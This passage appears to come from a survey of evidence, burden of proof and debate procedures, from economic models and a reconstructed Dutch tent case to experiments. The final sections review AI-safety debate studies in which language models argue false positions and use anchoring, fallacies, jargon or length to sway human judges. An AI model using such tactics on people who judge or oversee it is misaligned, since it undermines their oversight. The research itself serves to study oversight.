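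The decider has to interpret silence from both sides, and the burden of proof guides that interpretation. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compares an adversarial procedure, in which the parties present their evidence to the decider, with an inquisitorial one, in which the decider investigates alone. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better even if the decider is, on average, as well informed as the parties.

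A simplified version shows why. Take 1,000 disputes, in half of which the plaintiff is right. The plaintiff has proof of the truth in 80% of disputes and the defendant in 40%, independently of each other and of who is right. Each shows the proof if it helps and otherwise says nothing:

| | Plaintiff is right | Defendant is right |
|---|---|---|
| The party who is right shows proof | 400 | 200 |
| Both parties are silent | 100 | 300 |

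When both parties are silent, the defendant is right three times out of four, so a decider who always finds for her in these disputes makes 100 mistakes. A neutral investigator who discovers the truth in 60% of disputes, the average of the parties' chances, has to guess in the other 400 and gets about 200 wrong.

The adversarial decider would also make about 200 mistakes if it tossed a coin whenever both parties were silent. So in this example the whole advantage comes from putting the burden of proof on the plaintiff. With the burden on the defendant, the decider would make 300 mistakes, more than the neutral investigator.

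The better-informed party should bear the burden of proof here because silence is more suspicious from someone who usually has evidence. The same reasoning supports letting Dutch judges shift the burden to doctors, and presuming an AI system unsafe until its developer shows that it is safe.

Shin's 1996 version of the paper traces the advantage to increasing returns to a party's information. In the example, if the defendant has proof in 40% of disputes, raising the share in which the plaintiff has proof from zero to 40% leaves the number of mistakes at 300. Raising it from 40% to 80% reduces the number to 100. For the neutral investigator, equal improvements in information prevent equal numbers of mistakes.

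The advantage in the example disappears if each party has proof in 60% of disputes, because the decider then learns nothing from silence about who is right. The advantage can also reverse if one side is right more often to begin with. If plaintiffs are right in 800 of the 1,000 disputes and the original chances of having proof still apply, the decider should find for the plaintiff when both sides are silent. The decider then makes 120 mistakes, compared with 80 for the neutral investigator.

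The decider also needs a good idea of how often each party has evidence, and has to reason correctly when a party presents none. In an experiment reported in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Parker, 2000), the deciders did not reason in the way Shin assumes.

### Paying people to investigate

The parties in these models already have all the evidence they will get. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) instead study how to motivate someone to look for evidence. Their decider cannot observe how hard anyone has searched and can base rewards only on the final decision.

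Suppose a regulator can raise a fee, cut it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for raising it and separate evidence for cutting it. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the fee stays the same. Searching for either kind costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.4.

The regulator could hire two advocates and reward one if the fee goes up and the other if it goes down. Each earns the reward if his search succeeds and the other's fails, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A reward of about 42 therefore covers each advocate's search cost, and the regulator expects to pay about 20 in total, the cost of the two searches.

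The regulator has to reward a single investigator when the fee changes in either direction, because a reward for leaving it alone would encourage him to find nothing. If he searches for one kind of evidence, the probability that the fee changes is 0.4. If he searches for both, it is 0.48, since finding both kinds would leave the fee unchanged. The second search adds only 0.08 to his chance of a reward, so the reward has to be 125 to make that search worthwhile, and the regulator expects to pay 60.

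If each search succeeds at least half the time, the second search does not increase his chance of a reward, and no reward of this kind will make him do both. Nor will such a reward make him do both if he can search for one kind of evidence first and then decide whether to continue, because he will stop once he has found something.

The result depends on the regulator paying investigators based on the decision rather than the evidence they find. If the regulator could reward an investigator for each useful finding, the second search would no longer put his payment for the first at risk. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that depend on the information provided, and finds that hiring people who already favour one side costs less than hiring impartial ones. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim, 2014) also finds that advocates put in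 more effort in the adversarial system.

But more effort does not guarantee more disclosure. An advocate who finds evidence for the other side has a financial reason to hide it, and the other side may never find it. Recent papers model search and disclosure together. In *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026), a party with private information searches for evidence to show the decider. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) examines disclosure by someone who learns in secret.

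### Rules for a short debate

Even well-informed parties may not have time to present everything. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask how a decider should structure a debate that has room for only two arguments.

Two debaters dispute a question with five aspects, each of which favours one of them. The debater favoured by at least three aspects should win. Both debaters know all five aspects, and the decider knows none. A debater can show that an aspect favours him but cannot lie or bring up an aspect that favours his opponent. The decider announces in advance which arguments will win.

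There are 2⁵ = 32 possible states, and the aim is to find a rule that picks the wrong winner in as few of them as possible. If only one debater speaks and wins by showing any two favourable aspects, the decider makes ten mistakes, one for each state in which exactly two aspects favour the speaker. A better rule requires both aspects to come from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5}. A speaker with three or more favourable aspects always has such a pair. The decider makes a mistake only when the speaker has exactly two favourable aspects and they form one of the four allowed pairs, so there are four mistakes.

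If each debater presents one argument at the same time, the best rule produces an average of five mistakes. The best result is three, when one debater speaks first and the other replies under this rule:

| The first debater shows | The second debater wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose the first debater shows aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3. The first debater wins, even though each has made one argument. The second would have shown aspect 2 if it favoured him, so the decider can infer that aspects 1 and 2 both favour the first debater.

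The first debater also wins if he shows aspect 3 and his opponent replies with aspect 1. The two aspects carry equal weight, yet neither is a good enough answer to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their example has such a pair. The strength of a reply can therefore depend on which argument it answers, even if the two arguments concern unrelated facts.

They think people already argue somewhat like this. They asked 58 students to imagine an opponent citing an expert's report that one television channel had better programmes on Tuesday. About 69% thought that a report on Wednesday's programmes would be a better reply than an equally favourable one on Thursday's. Skipping Wednesday seems to concede that the opponent's channel was better that day too.

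A similar idea helps with a single speaker who can pick one result out of many. If each of ten independent tests has a 30% chance of favouring him, he has at least one favourable result to show 97% of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a solution that Fishman and Hagerty published in 1990. The decider puts the tests in order beforehand, and if the speaker shows the result of the fourth test, for instance, the decider infers that the first three were unfavourable.

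The decider can follow these rules without ignoring the evidence. For example, if the first debater raises aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3, the probability that the first deserves to win is 0.75. But the same game has another equilibrium, in which the debaters choose their arguments differently and the decider makes seven mistakes. Announcing the rule beforehand can help the debaters and the decider settle on the better equilibrium.

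A rule also has to be simple enough for people to follow. Suppose the five aspects are cities, some in the Far East and some elsewhere, and a reply has to concern a city from the same group as the city it answers. This rule is easy to state but produces seven mistakes. With the same groups, letting only one debater speak, and requiring two cities from the same group, produces four mistakes. So whether a debate is better than hearing one side depends on the rule.

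All of these results assume that debaters can only present proof. If the first debater may also make claims without proving them, the decider can avoid mistakes altogether. The first debater names three aspects that he says favour him, and the second wins only by proving that one of them does not. A false claim always fails, and nobody has to prove more than one aspect. This works only if the second debater knows the facts and can prove them. If he suspected that a claim was false but had no access to the evidence, he would lose.

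### Predicting what the adjudicator will accept

The economic models leave out most of the structure of arguments. Argumentation researchers have tried to add strategy to games that include this structure. Riveret, Prakken, Rotolo and Sartor (2007) model a party who does not know which premises the adjudicator will accept. They assign each premise a probability of acceptance and use the structure of the dispute to calculate the party's chance of winning.

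In a simplified version of the 500-euro case, the judge accepts the plaintiff's evidence about the signature with probability 0.8 and the defendant's evidence of insanity, if unanswered, with probability 0.5. The plaintiff then wins with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If he can add an admissible lab report that defeats the evidence of insanity with probability 0.6, the defence succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and his chance of winning rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

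The report is therefore worth 0.24 × 500 = 120 euros to him. If it costs 150 euros, he should not order it, even though it would help him win and might bring out the truth. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2008 version by Riveret and colleagues that weighs the costs and benefits of arguments in this way, so a party's best option can be to withdraw an argument.

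Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the judge's decisions about the premises are independent. But a judge who distrusts the evidence about the signature may also distrust the plaintiff's lab report. The parties also have to estimate the probabilities themselves, and the result is a prediction of what this judge will do. If the judge is biased, an accurate prediction will reflect that bias.

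### Finding a winning argument

Riveret and colleagues assume that the parties know which arguments are available to both sides. In practice, an argument can give the other side a premise it did not have. Governatori and colleagues use an example in which the police find a murder suspect's ID card near the scene. The suspect says that someone stole it. When the accuser says that nobody else was nearby, the suspect answers that he was in a facility elsewhere at the time. But nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so his alibi lets the accuser refute his claim that the card was stolen.

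In one model, two players share a set of facts and may share some rules for drawing conclusions from them, but each also has private rules. On each turn, a player reveals some private rules that, together with the public ones, prove their side of the case. The revealed rules become public, so the other player can use them too. A player who cannot prove their side has to pass and loses.

Revealing as little as possible is not always the best strategy, because a player sometimes needs an extra rule to block the opponent's next argument. But an extra rule can also supply the premise that the opponent needs, as the alibi did.

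Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether any set of private rules would win the current turn is *NP-complete*. This means anyone can check a proposed set quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds a winning set quickly in every case. A player with 30 private rules has more than a billion sets to choose from. They prove the result by translating another NP-complete problem, about which intentions an agent must give up to meet its obligations, into a choice of which rules to play.

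The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that ordinary disputes are hard. A party with five private rules has only 32 sets to try, and many large problems have a structure that makes them easier. The theorem also covers only a single turn, so it leaves out planning ahead, which requires a player to consider what the opponent might know.

In the logic that Governatori and colleagues use, the adjudicator can still work out what follows from the public rules in time proportional to their number. Finding a good argument can therefore be much harder than evaluating it, which is a reason to leave the search to the parties. But this difficulty also makes a party's silence less informative, since the party may have no good answer, may have one that would reveal something damaging, or may not have found one in time.

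### Fabricated evidence and unequal resources

Most of the economic models above assume that evidence is genuine. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, instead let the parties distort it at a cost. A plaintiff and a defendant both know the true damages, *x*, while the decider knows only their average in such cases, μ. Each party can stay silent or claim an amount *y*, which costs

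γ + ½(*y* − *x*)².

Here γ is the fixed cost of testifying, and the rest is the cost of exaggerating. Larger distortions cost disproportionately more, for example because an expert witness charges more to support them.

In the equilibrium they study, at most one party testifies. If the true damages are within γ of the average, μ, neither party testifies and the decider awards the average. Otherwise, the party the evidence favours testifies and exaggerates. With μ = 10 and γ = 2, a plaintiff with damages of about 13.1 claims 14. The decider expects the exaggeration, corrects for it and awards about 13.1.

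In the end the plaintiff gains nothing by exaggerating, but he does it anyway because the decider would discount even a truthful claim. The decider can therefore reach the right amount from false testimony if exaggerating costs the plaintiff something and the decider knows how much. If a party could fabricate any claim at no cost, the decider would learn nothing from the size of the claim.

Under Emons and Fluet's inquisitorial procedure, the decider chooses whether to hear neither party, one or both. This works better than the adversarial procedure, in which the parties choose whether to testify, if accuracy matters very little or a great deal. In the first case the decider can save the cost of testimony, and in the second the decider can insist on hearing someone. The adversarial procedure can be better when mistakes are not too harmful and the fixed cost of testifying is high, since the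 parties then testify only in the cases furthest from the average.

Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, focuses on deterring bad behaviour rather than discovering the truth. In his model, the cost of producing evidence depends on how a party behaved earlier, so even evidence that could be faked can be useful if it costs less to produce for those who followed the rules.

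In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, Emons and Fluet find that parties who report honestly but must pay to do so typically do not reveal everything. The decider can sometimes get a better outcome by barring one of them from reporting.

Unequal resources create a different problem, because a party that can afford more tests has more results to choose from. Suppose test results are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the true value is 50. If each side runs four tests and shows its most favourable result, the results shown will average 80 and 20, and the midpoint is correct. But if the side that wants a high value runs nine tests and the other runs one, the results shown will average 90 and 50, and the midpoint is 70, even though every result is genuine. A decider who knew how many tests each side had run could correct for the difference, so a duty to disclose every test would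 help even if the parties still chose which results to emphasise.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a decider who relies on each side's most favourable evidence with an investigator who averages a sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator is neutral. They find that neither system is always better.

Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation, which can lead to too little justice and large inequalities. The inquisitorial procedure may then be better overall, because the state controls all the spending.

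## A real court case rebuilt in the model

In *Formalising ordinary legal disputes*, Prakken (2008) applied the three-player game to a real Dutch civil case, which ran from 1974 to 1978 and concerned a camping tent. He chose it partly because it was routine, since software for lawyers would mostly have to handle routine cases.

### Who owned the tent

Van der Velde, who ran a pub, had a large tent at a camp site and wanted to sell it for 850 guilders, about 380 euros. His friend Nieborg was interested but could not afford it. Van der Velde let him use the tent anyway. Nieborg helped paint van der Velde's house, and Nieborg's wife helped with the housework. At some point Nieborg said they had done enough work to pay for the tent. Van der Velde was furious, said he had only lent it, and demanded it back. When Nieborg refused, van der Velde arrived with a group of people, threw Nieborg's son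 out of the tent and took it away.

A few months later he sold it to van der Weg for 850 guilders, which van der Weg's wife paid by doing housework for the van der Veldes. Van der Velde had denied making the same arrangement with Nieborg.

Nieborg sued van der Weg for the tent. Under the Dutch civil code of the time, a person who possessed a movable object in good faith was its owner. This favoured van der Weg, who had bought the tent and now had it. But anyone who had owned the object less than three years earlier and had lost it involuntarily, for instance to a thief, was still its owner. So Nieborg had to show that he had lost the tent against his will and that it was his when he lost it.

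Three witnesses described how the group took the tent, and van der Weg conceded the point. To show that the tent had been his, Nieborg's solicitor relied on a chain of legal presumptions:

1. Nieborg's son was in the tent and the family had been using it, so Nieborg held it.
2. The law presumes that someone who holds an object also possesses it, which means holding it as an owner would.
3. The law presumes that possession is in good faith.
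4. A possessor in good faith is the owner.

The fourth step applied the general rule to a moment in the past, and the courts disagreed about whether this was allowed. According to *Formalising Ordinary Legal Disputes* (Prakken, 2007), a longer report on the same case, the district court implicitly rejected the step and told Nieborg to prove his ownership. He lost an appeal against that order, but the Dutch supreme court accepted the step.

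The presumption in the second step had its own exception, for people who had begun by holding the object for someone else, as a borrower does. The supreme court therefore split the burden of proof. Nieborg had to prove that he had lost the tent involuntarily, and van der Weg had to prove that van der Velde had only lent it to Nieborg. In the logic behind the game, van der Weg became the proponent on the question of the loan, so balanced evidence on it would have favoured Nieborg.

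The district court found both points proved when the case returned to it, and van der Weg won. Nieborg would have lost under the first allocation too, since a court convinced of the loan could not have found that he had owned the tent. But the split matters for the reconstruction, because Nieborg now only had to raise doubt about van der Weg's witnesses.

### The evidence for a loan

A loan in the legal sense had three elements: van der Velde had given Nieborg the use of the tent, the use was free, and it was temporary. Van der Weg relied on testimony from van der Velde, from a cattle trader called Gjaltema and from a plasterer called van der Sluis. The last two mostly reported what Nieborg had told them.

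| | Van der Velde | Gjaltema | Van der Sluis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given for use | said so | heard it from Nieborg | heard it from Nieborg |
| Free | said so, and that Nieborg was grateful | Nieborg told him he was grateful | Nieborg told him he was grateful and could now go on holiday |
| Temporary | "for some time" | – | for the summer of 1974, when van der Velde had no time to use it |

Nieborg attacked this evidence in five ways. His main argument was that the use was not free, because the couple's work was payment. He argued that they had done far too much work for it to be a thank-you, and that van der Velde had accepted the same kind of work as payment from the van der Wegs.

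The other four attacks were undercutters. Two concerned van der Velde's honesty. He had an interest in the outcome, and he had testified that Nieborg said he and his wife could not go on holiday, but Nieborg produced a ticket for a Rhine cruise the couple took in 1974. Nieborg also claimed that van der Velde had actually been angry about the quality of the paintwork. Another attack was that Gjaltema and van der Sluis were lying, since they said little and repeated the story about holidays. The last was that Gjaltema could not know about a loan, because he had testified that when he helped put up the tent, he did not know whether Nieborg had borrowed it.

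### What the judge answered

The judge found the loan proved by the three testimonies taken together. In Prakken's reconstruction, the judge makes the argument for the loan afresh in the decision phase and then repeats Nieborg's five attacks, because they apply equally to the judge's version. The judge's replies decide what happens to each:

| Attack | Reply | Status at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The work was payment | none stated; Prakken supplies a priority argument | out |
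| Van der Velde is lying (interest, holidays) | witnesses often have an interest; the law does not bar him; the other two support him; Nieborg called no witnesses against him | out |
| Van der Velde is lying (reason for his anger) | Prakken reuses the last two points above | out |
| Gjaltema and van der Sluis are lying | none | in |
| Gjaltema could not know | none | in |

Prakken lists the attack on Gjaltema's knowledge among those the judge answered, but neither his sequence of moves nor the passage he quotes from the judgment contains an answer to it. The judge did answer an objection that nobody had raised, that none of the witnesses used *bruikleen*, the legal term for such a loan. The judge remarked that one could not expect a pub owner, a cattle trader and a plasterer to use it.

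The argument for the loan is out because the two attacks on it are unanswered. Nieborg's question "why was it a loan?" is then in, so van der Weg's objection to the chain of presumptions is out. The chain shows that Nieborg owned the tent when he lost it, so his claim is in. Nieborg therefore wins in the model, although he lost in court.

### Is the decision wrong, or the model?

Prakken thinks the judge's reasoning was flawed or at least incomplete. The judge defended van der Velde's honesty by pointing out that Gjaltema and van der Sluis supported him, but their honesty was in dispute too. Throughout the case, Nieborg had hinted that the three had conspired, in which case their agreement would not show that van der Velde was honest.

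The judge's silence was nevertheless lawful, because Dutch civil judges did not have to explain why they believed a witness or respond to the parties' arguments about credibility. However, *Evaluating Unclarity In Judicial Decisions* (2002) lists ignoring a party's essential arguments among the defects for which the supreme court faults a judgment. The honesty of two of the three witnesses was arguably essential here. Nieborg did not appeal again, so no higher court considered the question.

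The mismatch also depends on how the model treats silence. In the game, an adjudicator who does not answer an attack accepts it. In a court whose judges need not discuss credibility, silence more naturally means that the judge was not persuaded. Prakken reads it that way once, when the judge does not answer the argument that the work was payment. He takes the finding that the use was free to imply a preference for the evidence on that side. He considers doing the same for the two attacks on Gjaltema and van der Sluis, since a judge who relies on witnesses presumably believes them. He decides against it because the judge explicitly defended van der Velde and used the other two to do so. If he had treated those two attacks as rejected, van der Weg would have won in the model as well.

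A second difficulty is that the tree contains the whole argument for the loan as one move, so a successful attack on one witness defeats all of it. This fits poorly with Prakken's principles for combining arguments, under which a flawed testimony drops out and the others still count. Without Gjaltema, the other two witnesses still cover all three elements of a loan, so the attack on what he knew should not decide the case on its own. If van der Sluis's testimony drops out too, van der Velde's still covers everything, but the judge has lost an important reason to believe him. The attack on the honesty of both men is therefore the more serious omission.

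That attack was not strong, however. As Prakken points out, the witnesses had said only that Nieborg told them the family never went on holiday, which may not have been true. The judge could have answered the attack in a sentence. The decision was therefore probably defensible on the evidence, but the written reasons left out a step on which it depended. The model is useful for finding such a step, but it can't show that the missing answer would have been a bad one.

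When Prakken introduced the game, he suggested that one could use the rules of a procedure to assess the quality of a decision. He leaves open whether the law should require judges to meet such a standard. A duty to answer every attack would encourage parties to raise as many as possible, including worthless ones like the unsupported claim about the paintwork. A narrower duty could cover only attacks that would plausibly change the result if they were sound. Under that duty, the judge in the tent case would have had to discuss whether Gjaltema and van der Sluis were honest, but perhaps not what Gjaltema knew.

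### What fitted and what did not

The game's protocol did not match Dutch procedure. In the game, the turn goes to whoever is behind. In a Dutch civil case of the 1970s, the parties usually exchanged four documents, each with any number of claims and attacks, and neither the turn nor the end of the exchange depended on who was ahead. One reply in the tent case even came before the statement it answered, because the parties had discussed the dispute before going to court. Prakken therefore arranged the moves by what they replied to rather than by when they were made. He also left out the appeals and treated the supreme court's split of the burden of proof as if the first judge had ordered it.

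The reply structure worked much better. Prakken could represent nearly everything in the file as an attack on an earlier move or a surrender to it, and the calculation of what is in and out mostly gave sensible results. But each reply can have only one target, so van der Weg has to concede twice that Nieborg's son was in the tent, because Nieborg used that fact in two arguments. The game also has no move for denying a statement without giving an argument, so Prakken turned denials into questions.

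Nieborg's remark about the paintwork did not fit the logic well, because it offers a different explanation of van der Velde's anger and the logic has no direct way to represent competing explanations. Prakken therefore recast the remark as an attack on van der Velde's honesty.

Much of the reconstruction is interpretation. Nieborg wrote in a single paragraph that he had no burden of proof, and Prakken turned this into several moves in which Nieborg asks, point by point, why van der Weg should not have to prove the opposite. Prakken also added the claim that van der Velde had delivered the tent to van der Weg, which van der Weg's argument needed but he never stated. Finally, Prakken separated the three elements of a loan and tied them to particular statements by the witnesses, which van der Weg's solicitor had not done.

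Prakken had already studied the gaps in this file in *Incomplete Arguments in Legal Discourse*. He found that many of the arguments could plausibly be completed with an unstated premise, such as a statute or a common-sense generalisation. Others only looked incomplete, because they followed a standard pattern such as reasoning from witness testimony.

Prakken concludes that his game and the other dialogue games proposed in AI and law are better suited to analysing disputes than to regulating them. They might regulate a face-to-face debate or an exchange between a student and a tutoring program, but written civil disputes seem to him more like arguments between scholars, who answer one long document with another. A judge could still use the game after the parties have finished, by arranging their arguments in a tree and checking what he or she would have to address in a decision. The awkward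 protocol and repeated moves hardly matter for this purpose.

### Other real cases

Prakken and Sartor modelled two disputes, one over Mr L.'s archaeological items and the other over the school programme in *Schaffer v. Weast*. They used these disputes only to test the logic of burdens of proof and did not follow a complete case file in either.

*Argumentation Structures in Legal Dossiers*, by Sombekke, van Engers and Prakken, works through a complete case file, using argument diagrams rather than the adjudication game. An employee fell off a ladder while painting his employer's office, injured his knee and sued. The parties argued about whether the employer had done enough for safety and whether the employee had been reckless, mostly by comparing precedents. The employer cited a case in which an experienced worker cut herself making sandwiches and got nothing. The employee answered that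 he was not an experienced painter, and cited a case in which a worker won after falling off a ladder while changing a light bulb.

The judge found for the employer in a judgment much shorter than the parties' documents. The judge left several arguments unanswered and did not discuss whether the precedents applied. Arguments also went unanswered in the tent case, but here they included arguments about the law. Two files are too few to show how common this is, and Sombekke and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from theirs.

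They also found it hard to tell whether several reasons for one conclusion were meant to work together or separately. The employer gave two reasons for calling the employee reckless, and the text does not show whether refuting one would have been enough. Prakken had the same trouble with the tent, where the judge wrote that the testimonies convinced the court "when considered jointly". This could mean that each testimony was a separate reason that added weight, or that all three were necessary. In that case, the unanswered attack on Gjaltema's knowledge would defeat the argument after all.

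The employee's solicitor also said in interviews that he had held back information. He said lawyers often do this until the last moment to give the other side less time to respond. A tree that ignores the order of moves cannot represent this tactic.

### What a reconstruction can show

Prakken designed the game, chose the case, interpreted the file and judged how well the game fitted the case. He acknowledges that every reconstruction has a subjective element, and that he deliberately worded the attacks on the witnesses to match his own list of ways to question testimony.

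The exercise shows that the game can express the moves of an ordinary case, including a divided burden of proof and a dispute about witnesses. It also exposed faults in the protocol that an invented example would probably have hidden. But someone else might build a different tree from the same case file. The winner depends on how the reader interprets one judge's silence, so two careful people could disagree about the outcome.

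Prakken invited other researchers to model the case in their own systems and compare the results. A stricter test would be to give the file, without the judgment, to several people who had no part in designing the game and see whether they agree on which attacks need an answer. Even if they agreed, nobody can now check whether van der Velde sold the tent or lent it, so we cannot tell from this case whether the court or the model reached the right result.

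## Experiments on whether deciders reach the right answer

Experimenters can give deciders questions that, unlike the dispute over the tent, have a known answer. When no answer is known, they compare a decider's ruling with a real court's, or ask experts which of two hearings they prefer. These tests are weaker because a decider can agree with a court that was wrong, and a well-run hearing can still reach the wrong result.

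### Bias and adversarial presentation

*Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (Thibaut, Walker and Lind, 1972) tested a common argument for adversarial trials, that hearing two opposed advocates stops a decider from settling too early on the result he or she expects. The experimenters gave some participants an expectation about the outcome of a simulated case and varied whether opposed advocates or a single neutral person presented the case. Adversarial presentation reduced the effect of the expectation. This does not show that it made deciders more accurate, because some expectations are correct.

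Criticism began within a year, with *Legal decisionmaking and bias* (1973). Later critics asked how closely such simulations resemble the institutions they represent. Anderson and Hayden (1981), in *Questions of Validity and Drawing Conclusions from Simulation Studies in Procedural Justice*, call this resemblance *structural verisimilitude* and complain that some scholars ignored its limits when they recommended policies. Lind and Walker disputed such criticism. The critics' objection has some force here, because a participant who only listens to a neutral presenter cannot question witnesses or follow up a doubt as an investigating judge can.

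Adversarial procedure can also distort the evidence before it reaches the decider. In two other simulations, students watched a film of a fight and then talked to a student playing a lawyer. Those who talked to a partisan lawyer later slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology of adversarial procedure, argues that playing an adversarial role also skews people's view of the case towards their side. So a procedure might correct one bias in the decider but introduce others into the evidence.

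### Debate against a single adviser

Recent experiments come mostly from AI safety research. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI model judges. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixed results of early tests. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the text the debaters were arguing about. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when the debaters had no extra information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

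Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the policy constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it was still exploratory research.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, argued both sides of each pair in three rounds of up to 100 words per side. In a comparison condition, it acted as a single adviser, arguing for one statement and answering the judge's questions. The adviser argued for the true and the false statement in separate runs, so its advice could guide the judge to the truth only if the judge could recognize a bad argument.

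The five experiments had 507 human judges in total, and each judge took part only once. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. They chose a statement before the debate or advice and again afterwards. In some experiments they then discussed the question in a group:

| Procedure | Right at first | Right after debate or advice | Right after discussion |
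|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gain in the first row was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

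That gain is encouraging but modest. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Guessing would give 50%, so the judges started below chance and ended less than eight points above it.

The comparison with the adviser also does not clearly show that one procedure works better. The two groups started ten points apart, and the reported tests compare each group with its own starting point. A clear gain in only one group does not prove that the procedures differ. After the debate or advice, the groups were about nine points apart, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

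Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them. The questions also required unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning, so the results may not apply to a technical dispute in which each step of the reasoning depends on the last.

### Panels of human judges

Carro and colleagues also grouped their judges' answers into panels and counted the votes. With a simple majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With *weighted voting*, which gives more confident judges more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest result for human judges. Both gains were statistically significant.

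These figures are consistent with a total of 72 panels. After the debate, weighted voting got 47 of them right and simple voting got 45. Weighted voting was also two panels ahead before the debate, so both methods improved by 14 panels, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

Voting can help because it cancels out individual mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right about 65% of the time. The advantage disappears if they all make the same mistake, for instance because they share a false belief.

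Discussion did not improve the human panels' accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. That is a reason to record each judge's view before the panel meets.

### Rhetoric that helps either side

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can win votes with rhetoric. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Language models wrote the six speeches, and both sides had access to the whole story.

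The experimenters then had one side's arguments and rebuttals rewritten to use one of four tactics: anchoring the judge on information introduced early, logical fallacies, technical-sounding jargon, or greater length. They applied each tactic to the side that was right and to the side that was wrong, which produced 64 altered debates in addition to the four originals. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a culprit, with a small bonus for choosing correctly.

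The tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it used a tactic and 50% when its opponent did, a gap about twice the reported shift.

The estimates for the individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have come from that reason rather than from rhetoric.

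Two features of the design probably made the tactics look stronger than they would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the side using the tactic and moved none away. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the altered arguments. A live opponent could point out a fallacy or ask what a piece of jargon meant. The experiment therefore shows that people are open to these tactics when nobody exposes them, but not that debate fails to protect against them.

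Participants who correctly identified the side using a tactic voted for it 48% of the time, while the other participants did so 63% of the time. A warning might therefore help, but participants answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be quicker to call it manipulative.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story used the same order in every version, so this compares two stories with two others, which may have been harder. The two figures average about 52%, close to guessing. The stories were hard by design, because the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers had suspected most.

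Of the 242 participants who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Nobody has tested whether instructing judges to look at physical evidence would make them more accurate.

### Convincing readers and winning under the rules

The side that convinces readers may also differ from the side that wins under formal rules. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a platform on Prakken's rules for persuasion dialogue, the kind Paul and Olga had about the car. They used it for 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine systems built on the language models GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or retracting their own.

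Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts and judged which speaker was more persuasive. In the resulting ranking, all nine AI systems placed above all 13 students. In the ranking based on the debates, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The order of about 38% of all pairs of debaters differed between the two rankings.

Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well. But their platform had no adjudicator, and a debater who never conceded could not lose. Some language models may concede more readily than others, or than students do, however good their arguments are. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the comparison with a neutral adjudicator. Neither ranking measures who was right, because the debates were about political trade-offs.

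### Language models as judges of debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to language models. Without any special instructions, most of the models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the experimenters ran the models again and told them to hold a true general belief about the topic in half of the runs and a false one in the other half:

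| Judge | No assigned belief: before → after debate | Assigned belief: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
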